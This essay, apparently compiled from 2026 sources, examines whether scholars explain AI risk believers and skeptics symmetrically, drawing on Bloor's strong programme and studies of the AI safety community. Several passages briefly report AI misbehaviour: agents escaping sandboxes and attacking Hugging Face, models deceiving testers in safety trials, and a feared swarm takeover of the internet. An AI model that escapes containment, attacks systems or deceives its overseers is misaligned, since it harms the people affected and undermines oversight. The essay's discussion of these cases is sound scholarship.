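# Uneven scholarly attention to AI risk believers and AI risk skeptics

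## Who is being compared, and the rule that both sides be explained alike

Social research on artificial intelligence (AI) may have paid uneven attention to AI risk believers and AI risk skeptics. Sociologists, anthropologists and scholars of science studies (the social and historical study of how people make scientific and technical knowledge) have tried to explain why some people fear catastrophe from advanced AI. Skeptics' views can be explained too, but there is disagreement about whether researchers have examined skeptics as closely and in the same tone. The disagreement is partly about numbers and partly about the symmetry principle, a rule of method from the sociologist David Bloor in the 1970s. Under this rule, a researcher explains true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes.

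### Believers and skeptics

An AI risk believer thinks that advanced AI could plausibly kill or permanently disempower humanity. The word "believer" does not imply that the view is false. One of the clearest examples is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he wrote in September 2026 that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has stopped saving for retirement. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a similar view, held by the institute's research scientists, that smarter-than-human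 AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it comes this decade.

Soares describes a weaker version of his view, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence, and claims that it has become mainstream among AI researchers. Someone who puts the chance at 10% fits the definition of a believer as well as Soares does.

An AI risk skeptic rejects the believer's view or gives it little weight. Skeptics come in at least three kinds, which share little beyond that conclusion.

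An industry optimist is a founder, executive or investor who expects AI's benefits to far outweigh its risks, which they think people can manage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took this position at a conference in September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that safety is more an engineering issue than a legal one, and that humans can control AI systems because they build them. He concluded that there is less need for new regulation or a slowdown. His argument depends mostly on the inference that people can control what they build, which believers such as Soares reject.

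Accelerationists want faster AI development on principle. The best-known version is "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and entrepreneur also known as Beff Jezos. Adevărul's *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a Romanian newspaper article from October 2026, credits Verdon with the idea that acceleration is a natural direction of the universe. On this view, stagnation means decline and progress is almost a moral duty. The article reports the movement's slogan as "Accelerate or die", but a slogan is weak evidence of what a person believes or how they came to believe it.

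A dismissive researcher is someone in machine learning or computer science who regards catastrophic AI risk as unfounded or not worth attention. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. He said that society may sometimes need to talk about far-fetched things, but that such talk does harm once it becomes the dominant discourse. In the same interview he faults AI companies for bad engineering practices and stupid experiments, so he does not dismiss every danger.

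### Why the division is untidy

Some people belong to two of these kinds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. That makes him a dismissive researcher, and his new company, AMI Labs, also gives him an industry position.

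The heads of the leading laboratories are harder to place. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, but in September he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this could outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little supervision, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm that is more capable and just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

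Yet Amodei opens the same essay with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He argues that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and he says that pacing does not mean halting training. Semafor reported that in another long essay, published eight months earlier, he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness while treating an AI seizure of power as plausible. He is a believer by the wording of the definition, but his job and many of his hopes place him close to the industry optimists.

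His rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators, in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the whole plan, and the companies continue to invest heavily in more capable systems. Neither reply includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and a person can favour a slower pace for many reasons.

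Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the other side, though less flatly than the headlines suggest. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as writing that each laboratory has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, which implies that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. But he also said that Meta had held back its own Muse model for several months over safety and security, and he urged companies to put most of their computing power into serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) adds that he supports independent evaluators. In public at least, he and Amodei disagreed more about who should set the pace than about whether caution was needed.

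Observers quickly looked for motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Jordan told Cerf that the calls for regulation were "theater" and a ready-made excuse for future shareholders. Commercial interest may well be part of the explanation, but it is weak on its own, because Huang and Zuckerberg also have commercial interests and they offer reassurance. Something else has to explain why one chief executive warns and another does not.

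The comparison is untidy partly because of its categories. "Believer" refers to an opinion about danger, "industry optimist" to an opinion and a job, and "accelerationist" to a preference about speed, so one person can fit several labels or just one. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues for pacing from the accelerationist side, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Some skeptics fit none of the three labels. Zeteo, the outlet that ran the essay by Soares, paired it with one by Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry who doubts the warnings of human extinction. Anyone who counts studies of the two sides has to decide where to put such people, and the totals depend on that decision.

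### How researchers find out why people hold a view

Social scientists mostly use four methods for this, and each is good at something different.

In ethnography, a researcher spends months or years with a group, attends its meetings and meals, and records what people do as well as what they say. This is the best way to see how a newcomer picks up a belief, whose opinion counts, and which doubts people voice only in private. But it depends on access, and a discussion group may welcome an anthropologist whom a company's lawyers would turn away. Even a successful ethnography covers a few places at most.

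Interviews give people's own account of their reasons. An interviewer can ask when someone changed their mind, which argument persuaded them, and what would change their mind back. But people tidy their memories. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he feels the urgency of AI's benefits personally. An interviewer could ask whether that feeling led him to the field or became part of the story afterwards, but his answer would still be his own account.

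Discourse analysis is the close study of texts and speech, including the words people choose, the comparisons they make and what they leave out. For example, three of the skeptics already introduced, who have different jobs, all describe the problem as an engineering fault. Huang calls safety an engineering issue. LeCun told Forlini that the July agents got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan blames bad engineering practices. That description implies that someone is responsible for the problem and that it can be fixed. An analyst can establish this pattern from public documents, without anyone's permission, but can't tell from them whether this view of the problem makes the men calm or results from their calm.

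Researchers use surveys to ask many people the same questions and learn how common a view is and what goes along with it, such as age, training or employer. Surveys reveal little about people's reasons and cannot by themselves distinguish causes from correlations, but they are good at exposing explanations that only sound right. Jordan told Cerf that many of the young people at AI companies who worry about extinction are not really engineers, come from the humanities or philosophy, and meet to trade grand ideas as people once did in Parisian cafés. Suppose a survey found that a third of the worried employees had studied humanities. If a third of the unworried employees had too, the finding would not support the idea that studying humanities explains the worry. The unworried employees are a comparison group, meaning people without the belief who answer the same questions so that a researcher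 can test a supposed cause. Without one, a study may describe believers' lives very well without showing what made them believe.

### Bloor's four tenets

Bloor's *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) is the best-known statement of the idea that a researcher should ask the same questions of both sides. Bloor, a member of the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh, called his approach the strong programme.

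Bloor opposed what he called the weak programme, which used social causes to explain beliefs only where reason had failed. A historian who wondered why educated people once accepted phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character, would look for bias, political interest or money. The same historian would explain a successful theory by saying that it revealed a fact of nature, leaving sociology little to add.

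He replaced it with four requirements for the sociology of knowledge:

- Causality: the researcher looks for the conditions that bring a belief about. Bloor expected social causes to work together with causes of other types.
- Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need an explanation, and so do rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures.
- Symmetry: the explanations are of the same style. In Bloor's wording, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes, "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs".
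- Reflexivity: the same patterns of explanation must apply to sociology itself.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. Impartiality requires a researcher to explain both true and false beliefs, and symmetry requires the same kinds of explanation for both. A researcher who explains false beliefs by psychology and true ones by evidence is impartial but breaks the rule of symmetry.

Bloor applied reflexivity to his own unit in an interview with Briatte (2007). He said that David Edge, who made the appointments, had trained as a radio astronomer and probably picked people who shared his taste for causal explanation. Bloor, the founder of the strong programme, was giving a social cause for its outlook, and he did not suppose that this made the programme wrong.

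Symmetry matters most while a controversy is unresolved. People who argued over phrenology at the time did not know how the dispute would end. They had observations, teachers, rivals and reputations to go on, as people who argue about AI do now. A historian of phrenology who breaks the rule at least knows the outcome. A researcher who attributes believers' fears to their social circle and skeptics' calm to their good sense is assuming that the skeptics are right, which nobody yet knows.

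In the case of Soares and Huang, the rule asks a researcher to find out about each man's friends, training and income, and the arguments he finds convincing. The answers may differ a great deal, and one side may have better evidence. Suppose two people read the temperature from two thermometers, one of them broken. Each believes the reading because each has learned to trust thermometers, so the same kind of explanation covers both beliefs, even though one is wrong. Under the rule, an explanation can include reasons and evidence, so long as the researcher looks for their influence on both sides. A researcher can follow the rule without accepting the form of relativism about knowledge that the Edinburgh group also defended, which scientists and philosophers fiercely criticized. Even this modest version is open to dispute, since the philosopher Larry Laudan held that well-reasoned beliefs may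 need a different kind of explanation from other beliefs.

### Attention, stance and explanation

Complaints that scholars treat one side unfairly tend to mix up three things. An attention gap is a difference in how much scholars study each side. A stance gap is a difference in how favourably they describe each side. Asymmetric explanation means explaining one side's view by social or psychological causes and the other's by reasons and evidence.

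Differences in attention, explanation and stance can each occur alone. If anthropologists published twenty studies of believers and two of accelerationists, all even-tempered, and asked about friends, money, training and arguments in every study, only the amount of attention would differ. If a book had five courteous chapters on each side, but explained believers' fear by the company they keep in Berkeley and skeptics' calm by their understanding of the software, only the kind of explanation would differ. If anthropologists mocked industry optimists in ten studies and admired believers in ten others, but asked the same questions in all twenty, only the stance would differ.

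A field that explained believers at length but rarely explained skeptics would, taken as a whole, fall short of Bloor's tenet of impartiality, even if every study in it was sound. Asymmetric explanation directly breaks his tenet of symmetry. None of his tenets concerns tone, so a rude study can still be symmetrical. Rudeness is also not confined to descriptions of one side. Adevărul, for example, calls accelerationism the new religion of modernity.

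People in the AI risk debate routinely give reasons for their own side's views but explain their opponents' views by psychology or circumstance. LeCun told Forlini that followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" when they work in AI laboratories, but he justified his own lack of concern about the July incident by pointing to the faulty sandboxes. A believer who attributed Huang's confidence to Nvidia's sales, and Soares's fear to the strength of the argument, would be doing the same thing in reverse. Jordan treats some believers this way but not others. In the interview with Cerf, he explains the young employees' worry by their age, their surroundings and their wish for attention. He remarks that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who shares their worry, has never founded a company that serves real people, but then he lays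 out the argument as he understands it: scientists have worked out how the brain learns, engineers can copy it in silicon, and many copies that pool what they learn will improve exponentially. He replies that none of these steps is credible. Jordan thus answers Hinton's argument but offers the twenty-five-year-olds no such answer, although the same argument may well have persuaded them.

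## What researchers have written about people who fear AI catastrophe

Scholars have also taken an interest in the young employees whose worry Jordan attributed to their age and surroundings. Scholars of religion were the first to write about circles like theirs, followed by historians of political ideas. More recently, sociologists, anthropologists and information scientists have studied "AI safety", the field that aims to prevent harm from AI. Most of these scholars study how a community recruits, argues and spends money. Only a few ask how a particular person came to expect catastrophe.

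### AI safety as an epistemic culture

The fullest study of that community by outsiders is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. It examines how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and sustain the community. All five researchers worked at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. The journal First Monday published the paper in a special issue that also included Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's attack on the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence.

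An epistemic culture is the set of customs by which a group decides that it knows something. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in the 1990s by comparing high-energy physicists, who worked in very large teams and interpreted signals from detectors, with molecular biologists, who worked in small groups and handled their material directly. Any field can be studied by asking what counts as evidence, who may judge it, and where a claim has to appear before others build on it. A claim about a new drug normally has to hold up in a clinical trial and pass peer review. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that people in AI safety post research on web forums without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because they think the matter is urgent.

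Ahmed's team first looked at whom the FTX Future Fund had supported. This was the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange went bankrupt in 2022. The team then mapped several overlapping groups that, they argue, have merged into one: effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the welfare of people in the far future) and students of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Starting from a list of grants is sensible because the community has no membership list. But it probably leads researchers towards people who depend on philanthropy and away from senior professors or executives who never needed a grant.

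Ahmed and colleagues' introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, browses the forums and takes a job building language models. The student eventually realises that one community has shaped their major life decisions. Ahmed and colleagues trace such paths through four kinds of activity, which they call sites.

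Newcomers usually start with online community-building, which includes forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours, a careers service in the effective altruism movement, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It also advertises jobs it thinks could help prevent catastrophe, at employers from OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed's impression is that many people mostly want a place where others take these ideas seriously and nobody stigmatises them. She has met people who wore the movement's clothing but said they were not really effective altruists and just liked the community.

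Another site is forecasting, in which members give numerical estimates of, for example, the year when AI will match human beings or the chance of a disaster. Ahmed told Overthink that AI safety organisations also poll people on whether they expect AI to kill everyone and pass the results to journalists and policymakers, much as older think tanks do for their own causes. The summary of another podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describes a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". That is a strong claim, because as well as spreading worry, polls can reveal that people who have never heard of the community are already worried.

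Research papers are the site closest to ordinary science. Many concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Researchers try to find out what people value, encode it in a system, and test whether the system keeps to it in different situations. Ahmed thinks some of the resulting fixes are useful, such as a watermark that lets a teacher see that a machine wrote an essay. But she wonders why such limited work needs a heroic story about saving the future.

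The remaining site is the prize competition, in which a sponsor sets a question, offers money for good answers and judges the entries. Competitions attract newcomers and let sponsors influence which problems the field considers interesting. The paper's main argument is that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forum reader might enter a competition, find a job through it and write papers that bring in more forum readers.

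This explanation relies mostly on social causes. It also includes reasons, since the imaginary student reads a book full of arguments and may have been persuaded by them. But Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community holds together, and answering that doesn't show what convinced any one member.

They also acknowledge that they "will not explore other, parallel communities in depth", because they want a rich description of this one. The one neighbouring community they discuss is AI ethics, whose researchers and activists work on present harms such as biased hiring software. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know which of the four activities matter. Machine learning as a whole also has forums, job boards, competitions and confident predictions, and many people take part in all of them without coming to fear extinction.

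The published paper is restrained in tone. Its stated purpose is to understand how the community combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so that others can evaluate claims that are gaining influence. Ahmed was much sharper when she spoke to Overthink. She said that institutions "so quickly fell for this hype", called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt, and wished that interviewers would ask the field's leaders what everyone stands to lose if those leaders are wrong. But she also said that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and she agreed with a friend who did not want to discard everything the community was working on.

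Ahmed also told Overthink about a second study, in which the team asked people working in alignment what they do every day and how they know they are making progress. Princeton CITP announced a talk on both projects while they were in progress. Ahmed models her work on that of the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s and asked what they thought they were doing when they did AI. Asking this gives more room to people's own reasons than mapping grants and forums does, and Ahmed's more sympathetic remarks come from the interviews.

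The community itself responded little, at least on one forum popular with AI safety researchers. Someone shared the abstract and introduction there and received three comments, none of which disputed the thesis. One reader found the text hard to get through and couldn't find its main point. The person who had shared it replied that somebody else had written it, and the remaining comment was about formatting.

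Writers close to the field have engaged more with the substance. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes Ahmed and colleagues on how widely the community's members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Frazier, a law professor who directs the Center for Law and AI Risk, finds this reassuring. He argues that people from so many countries, professions and financial positions are hard to dismiss as an exclusive group. Ahmed's team treat the same spread as a source of influence that needs scrutiny. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is closer to their view. It argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, which freed them from academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

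People who share the field's concerns have also criticized its standards of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles to make safety claims easier to check. Navaie accepts that some AI failures could be irreversible, and argues that this calls for unusually strict evidence. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. Navaie also describes independent verification as limited in mainstream AI research, so the lack of it does not set believers apart from their colleagues.

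### Transhumanists, apocalypse and philanthropy

Earlier scholars studied some of the same circles through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Some transhumanists expect a "singularity", when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, examined popular science books by writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found that the books follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypse, in which a flawed world will be transformed and those who live in the new world will have new bodies. Geraci explains this largely by cultural inheritance, a social cause.

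But Geraci's main subjects were hopeful. Kurzweil, for example, looks forward to a merger of people and machines, so he fits poorly in a literature about fear. The anthropologist Beth Singler covers both hope and despair in *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), which also uses the study of religion to examine expectations of superintelligence. The comparison with religion can help explain how a story about the future is built, but it can't show that people believe the story without good reasons. Adevărul has also applied it to accelerationists, so it isn't limited to believers in AI risk.

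Apolline Taillandier, a researcher in politics at Cambridge, has discussed the reasons at greater length. For a political history of transhumanism since the 1970s, she read published and archival material and interviewed 46 people in transhumanism, effective altruism and existential risk studies. She met them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021. She then carried out 15 more interviews on AI safety for a study with two sociologists of science and health. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares how effective altruists decide that neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety deserve money.

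One of their examples is a funder that changed its mind. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views, partly because few people in a better position to judge had endorsed it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he went on to run, reversed its position after informal talks with researchers and investors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter about AI had led Karnofsky to conclude that no academic field could claim expertise on the risks of advanced AI, so the silence of academics was weaker evidence than he had thought. Between 2016 and 2023 the foundation directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research.

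Taillandier and colleagues describe this as an entrepreneur's intuition. Karnofsky, however, gives his reasons, reporting what he read, what he inferred from it, and why his earlier inference was wrong. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a person can have reasons for making a bet.

Two of their interviewees are even more useful for comparing reasons with social causes. A graduate student in computer science at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew of machine learning. Arguments from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with the value of future people's lives, convinced him to work on it. A computer science professor said that he might research AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students. Studies of believers seldom record this kind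 of financial pressure against working on AI safety, and anyone who attributes belief to philanthropic money needs to take it into account.

The comparison of three causes also partly substitutes for a comparison group. Effective altruists share a method and much of their social life, yet they disagree about whether AI deserves priority over malaria, and interviewees described tension between the movement's leaders and ordinary members over this. Membership alone therefore does not explain why someone puts AI first. This comparison is weaker than one with skeptics, since a person may think AI is very dangerous and still give to malaria charities because their results are easier to measure.

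The study criticises the movement's ambition to remake whole fields of expertise, but its tone is even. Taillandier and colleagues note that others have "widely disparaged" effective altruism and seldom studied how it works. They treat its internal quarrels as ordinary disputes over evidence rather than proof of a basic flaw. They also quote members who have doubts, including one who hoped that longtermism was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher whose work Ahmed recommended on Overthink, is more suspicious. She distinguishes a public effective altruism, concerned with causes such as animal welfare, from a core that includes the more contestable ideas about AI. Ahmed summarised her view as the public causes smuggling in the core ones. That theory would explain how newcomers encounter the idea of AI risk but not why they accept it, since many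 people reject ideas they encounter.

### Fieldwork among engineers and on forums

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student in anthropology at Yale, studies AI researchers and developers rather than a movement. In April 2024, the Wenner-Gren Foundation approved a grant for his ethnography of how AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area reckon with their technologies' effects on society (*Spencer Marc Kaplan*). The puzzle behind his dissertation, according to NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge (*Spencer Kaplan*), is that many of these researchers and developers build today's most capable generative systems but often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. Kaplan examines how they study and deploy these systems using techniques borrowed from the human sciences and the management of workers.

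Spencer Kaplan, who once worked at an AI startup, presents himself in Foresight Institute's *Spencer Kaplan* as an anthropologist of those who live most closely with the technology. His choice of people matters for explaining belief because a group of engineers is likely to include calm colleagues who do the same work as the worried ones, while a grant list or discussion forum mostly leads to people who already worry. Daily work may itself cause concern, if someone who trains a model and can't explain its behaviour takes that as evidence about future models. The descriptions of Kaplan's project set out a question but leave the answer to his dissertation.

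Sociologists offered a more institutional account at a conference in August 2026. For *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, they analysed a selection of technical safety experiments, mapped who publishes with whom, and read job advertisements. They found that experimenters make speculative dangers concrete, for instance by building a small version of a feared situation or putting a model under stress to see what it does. They also found that people with mixed credentials link universities to companies. They interpret AI safety as a space between established fields, where universities, firms, non-profits and governments trade skills and money. They expressly decline to treat the contradictions in AI safety as signs of immaturity or deception.

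Scholars' studies of AI safety experiments bear directly on belief in AI risk. If a safety researcher watches a model deceive its tester in a small trial, the researcher has a reason to worry, but it comes from a trial the researcher designed. A sociologist can describe that design without deciding whether the worry is justified.

Other research focuses on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, a movement devoted to better reasoning that overlaps with effective altruism. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how people discuss AI risk there, includes a profile of the forum's users. According to this profile, 56.5% work in computing, 67.1% are atheists, and 63.9% accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and votes from members with higher standing count for more, so established members have more influence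 over what others read.

Those percentages do not establish a cause of belief in AI catastrophe. They describe users of a forum, some of whom doubt that AI will be catastrophic, and unworried programmers in San Francisco may be just as likely to be atheists. The forum's voting system is a more plausible cause because it could make popular views more visible, but testing this would require evidence that users change their minds after reading highly rated posts.

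This research also allows a loose check on Jordan's claim that many of the worried young people in AI companies come from the humanities or philosophy. Ahmed told Overthink that the people her team saw entering AI safety had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, with some philosophy. Neither Jordan nor Ahmed gives a count of company employees, but Ahmed's observation and the forum's figures both suggest that technical training is common among people who worry.

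Luma's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* later announced new fieldwork by Ahmed on the utopias and dystopias that AI engineers in the United States imagine. Journalists have done similar work. 80,000 Hours, the careers service that Ahmed's team had examined, interviewed Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who calls her reporting on the city's AI scene an "anthropology of disruption". The interview includes the observation that talent flows to a few laboratories partly because people believe that anyone without shares in frontier AI will lose all economic leverage, a fear that someone can hold without expecting extinction.

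Studies of "AI safety" are not quite the same as studies of AI risk believers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition, that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. They ask whether researchers and organisations talk that way, and find that they tend to describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophe from future systems. By contrast, an older history, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), treats Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on safety, and the AI Now Institute, which works on social harms, as part of the same professional activism. It counts the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, signed by several thousand AI researchers, among the movement's achievements.

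*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) accounted for 34.9%, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for 19.3%, and alignment training for 18.2%. Catastrophic risk was almost absent, and about 1% of the papers studied people. The paper compares this record unfavourably with AI ethics research, which has documented harm to Black communities. The count could mean that many safety researchers do not much fear catastrophe, or that they fear it but write about it elsewhere. Peer-reviewed papers alone can't show which is true, because forums are one of the community's main places for publishing ideas.

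### Believers who study one another

Believers also interview each other, usually to find out what their colleagues think will happen. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts the same list of questions between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked what the first human-level AI will look like, when it will arrive, and whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by what route and with what probability. The experts were also asked which research would reduce the risk most, whether that research could backfire, and what big mistakes the AI safety community has made. McLean told them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to other people's opinions.

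McLean found more disagreement than he had expected. Seven respondents thought that the first human-level AI would broadly resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, while two explicitly rejected it. Some were more concerned about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Four thought it likely that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. These numbers are minimums, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone and respondents may have held views they did not mention.

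The mistakes respondents named overlap with what outsiders have written. Some named insularity, too little independent thought, too much reliance on theoretical argument, and support for leading AI companies that encouraged a race. Others faulted the movement for pushing weird or extreme views, or for calling for a pause in AI development. These interviews do not fit very well with the view that believers merely repeat a shared doctrine.

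McLean acknowledges that he chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion and partly because he could reach them, and that all of them at least somewhat accepted that AI is an existential risk. Several criticised MIRI, the organisation that Soares leads, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply, so the interviews don't include its views. Many of the respondents also commented on drafts, which helps accuracy but may soften criticism.

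Unlike outside researchers, McLean treats the answers as possible evidence about whether the danger from AI is real, how it would arise and what would reduce it. Ahmed and colleagues study how the community produces and circulates such answers. The interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were also about the future. In August and September 2025, AI researchers, many of them current or former staff of leading companies, spoke for 40 to 60 minutes each about whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would respond and what regulators should forbid. Neither McLean nor the 2025 interviewers asked respondents when they first became worried or who persuaded them.

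An effective altruist who visited Berkeley in February 2023 and wrote about it for others in the movement came closer to sociology. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked casually with about thirty, most of them involved in alignment. The visitor asked about social pressure: which opinions people found hard to voice, which topics the community made it hard to think about clearly, and what made them feel alienated. The visitor turned some of the answers into short vignettes under invented names, asked those people to correct them, and recorded months later whether each person still endorsed the account. The visitor meant some vignettes to be typical and chose others because they were surprising, so they show what can happen in the community but not how often.

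In one account, a young researcher avoids basic questions because he fears that potential mentors will think him stupid. A newcomer is overjoyed to meet people who take the end of the world seriously. Another person, whose friends and colleagues are mostly in the movement, suspects that many of them would drift away if he decided that his calling lay elsewhere. Somebody else has noticed that people justify their life choices with arguments and play down the social reasons, which leaves him unsure what to believe. These accounts suggest that friendship and ambition may keep people in the community, or keep them quiet, after they begin to have doubts. But these pressures need not have caused the belief in the first place, since someone could feel all of them and still have been persuaded by an argument.

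Insiders have also offered cultural explanations of their own field. *AI safety undervalues founders* traces the field's admiration for researchers to the academics and individual technologists who started effective altruism and rationalism. In the movement's slang, rationalists prize "wizard power", the ability to make an original discovery, above "king power", the ability to raise and lead an army of researchers. This explains whom the field rewards in social terms and takes the risk itself for granted.

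The line between insiders and outsiders is not always clear. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a survey and interviews with experts in both AI safety and AI ethics about the role of research on people in their work. In a statement of their own position, the researchers say that they are academics in computer and information science and that three of them also engage with technical AI safety. Readers can then consider how the researchers' background may have shaped their questions, much as Bloor did for his colleagues in Edinburgh.

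For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, both believers and skeptics, while on a Cambridge fellowship. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

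Field describes both clusters by what they believe about the technology, which treats them alike. The finding about familiarity is easier to use one-sidedly. A survey taken once can't show whether people read about the risk before or after they began to worry, and people who already worry have much more reason to learn the vocabulary than people who find the whole idea implausible. A believer could still conclude that skeptics are calm because they haven't met the arguments, which would credit believers with reasoning and put skepticism down to ignorance.

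## What researchers have written about optimists, accelerationists and dismissive researchers

Field surveyed skeptics and believers together, which few other researchers have done. Most research on skeptics deals with only one of the three kinds. Historians and sociologists have written about the outlook of Silicon Valley, cultural theorists about accelerationism, and anthropologists about computer science laboratories. Much of their work does not concern the dangers of AI. Fewer researchers have directly studied why people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and most of those researchers think that it could.

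### Industry optimists and the Californian ideology

The best-known account of Silicon Valley's outlook is "The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They argued that people in the Valley had combined the counterculture's hope of personal freedom with faith in free markets, and expected information technology to deliver both. Fred Turner's 2006 history traced the same combination through Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, whose circle helped turn the computer from a symbol of bureaucracy into a symbol of liberation. More recently, the social scientists Oliver Nachtwey and Timo Seidl analysed texts by technology entrepreneurs and found a "solutionist ethic", the belief that social problems have technical solutions that a company can sell at a profit.

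These works explain a general faith in technology. That faith is a poor explanation of why an executive dismisses the danger of AI, because many people who believe in the danger, including Amodei, share it, and alignment research is itself a search for a technical solution.

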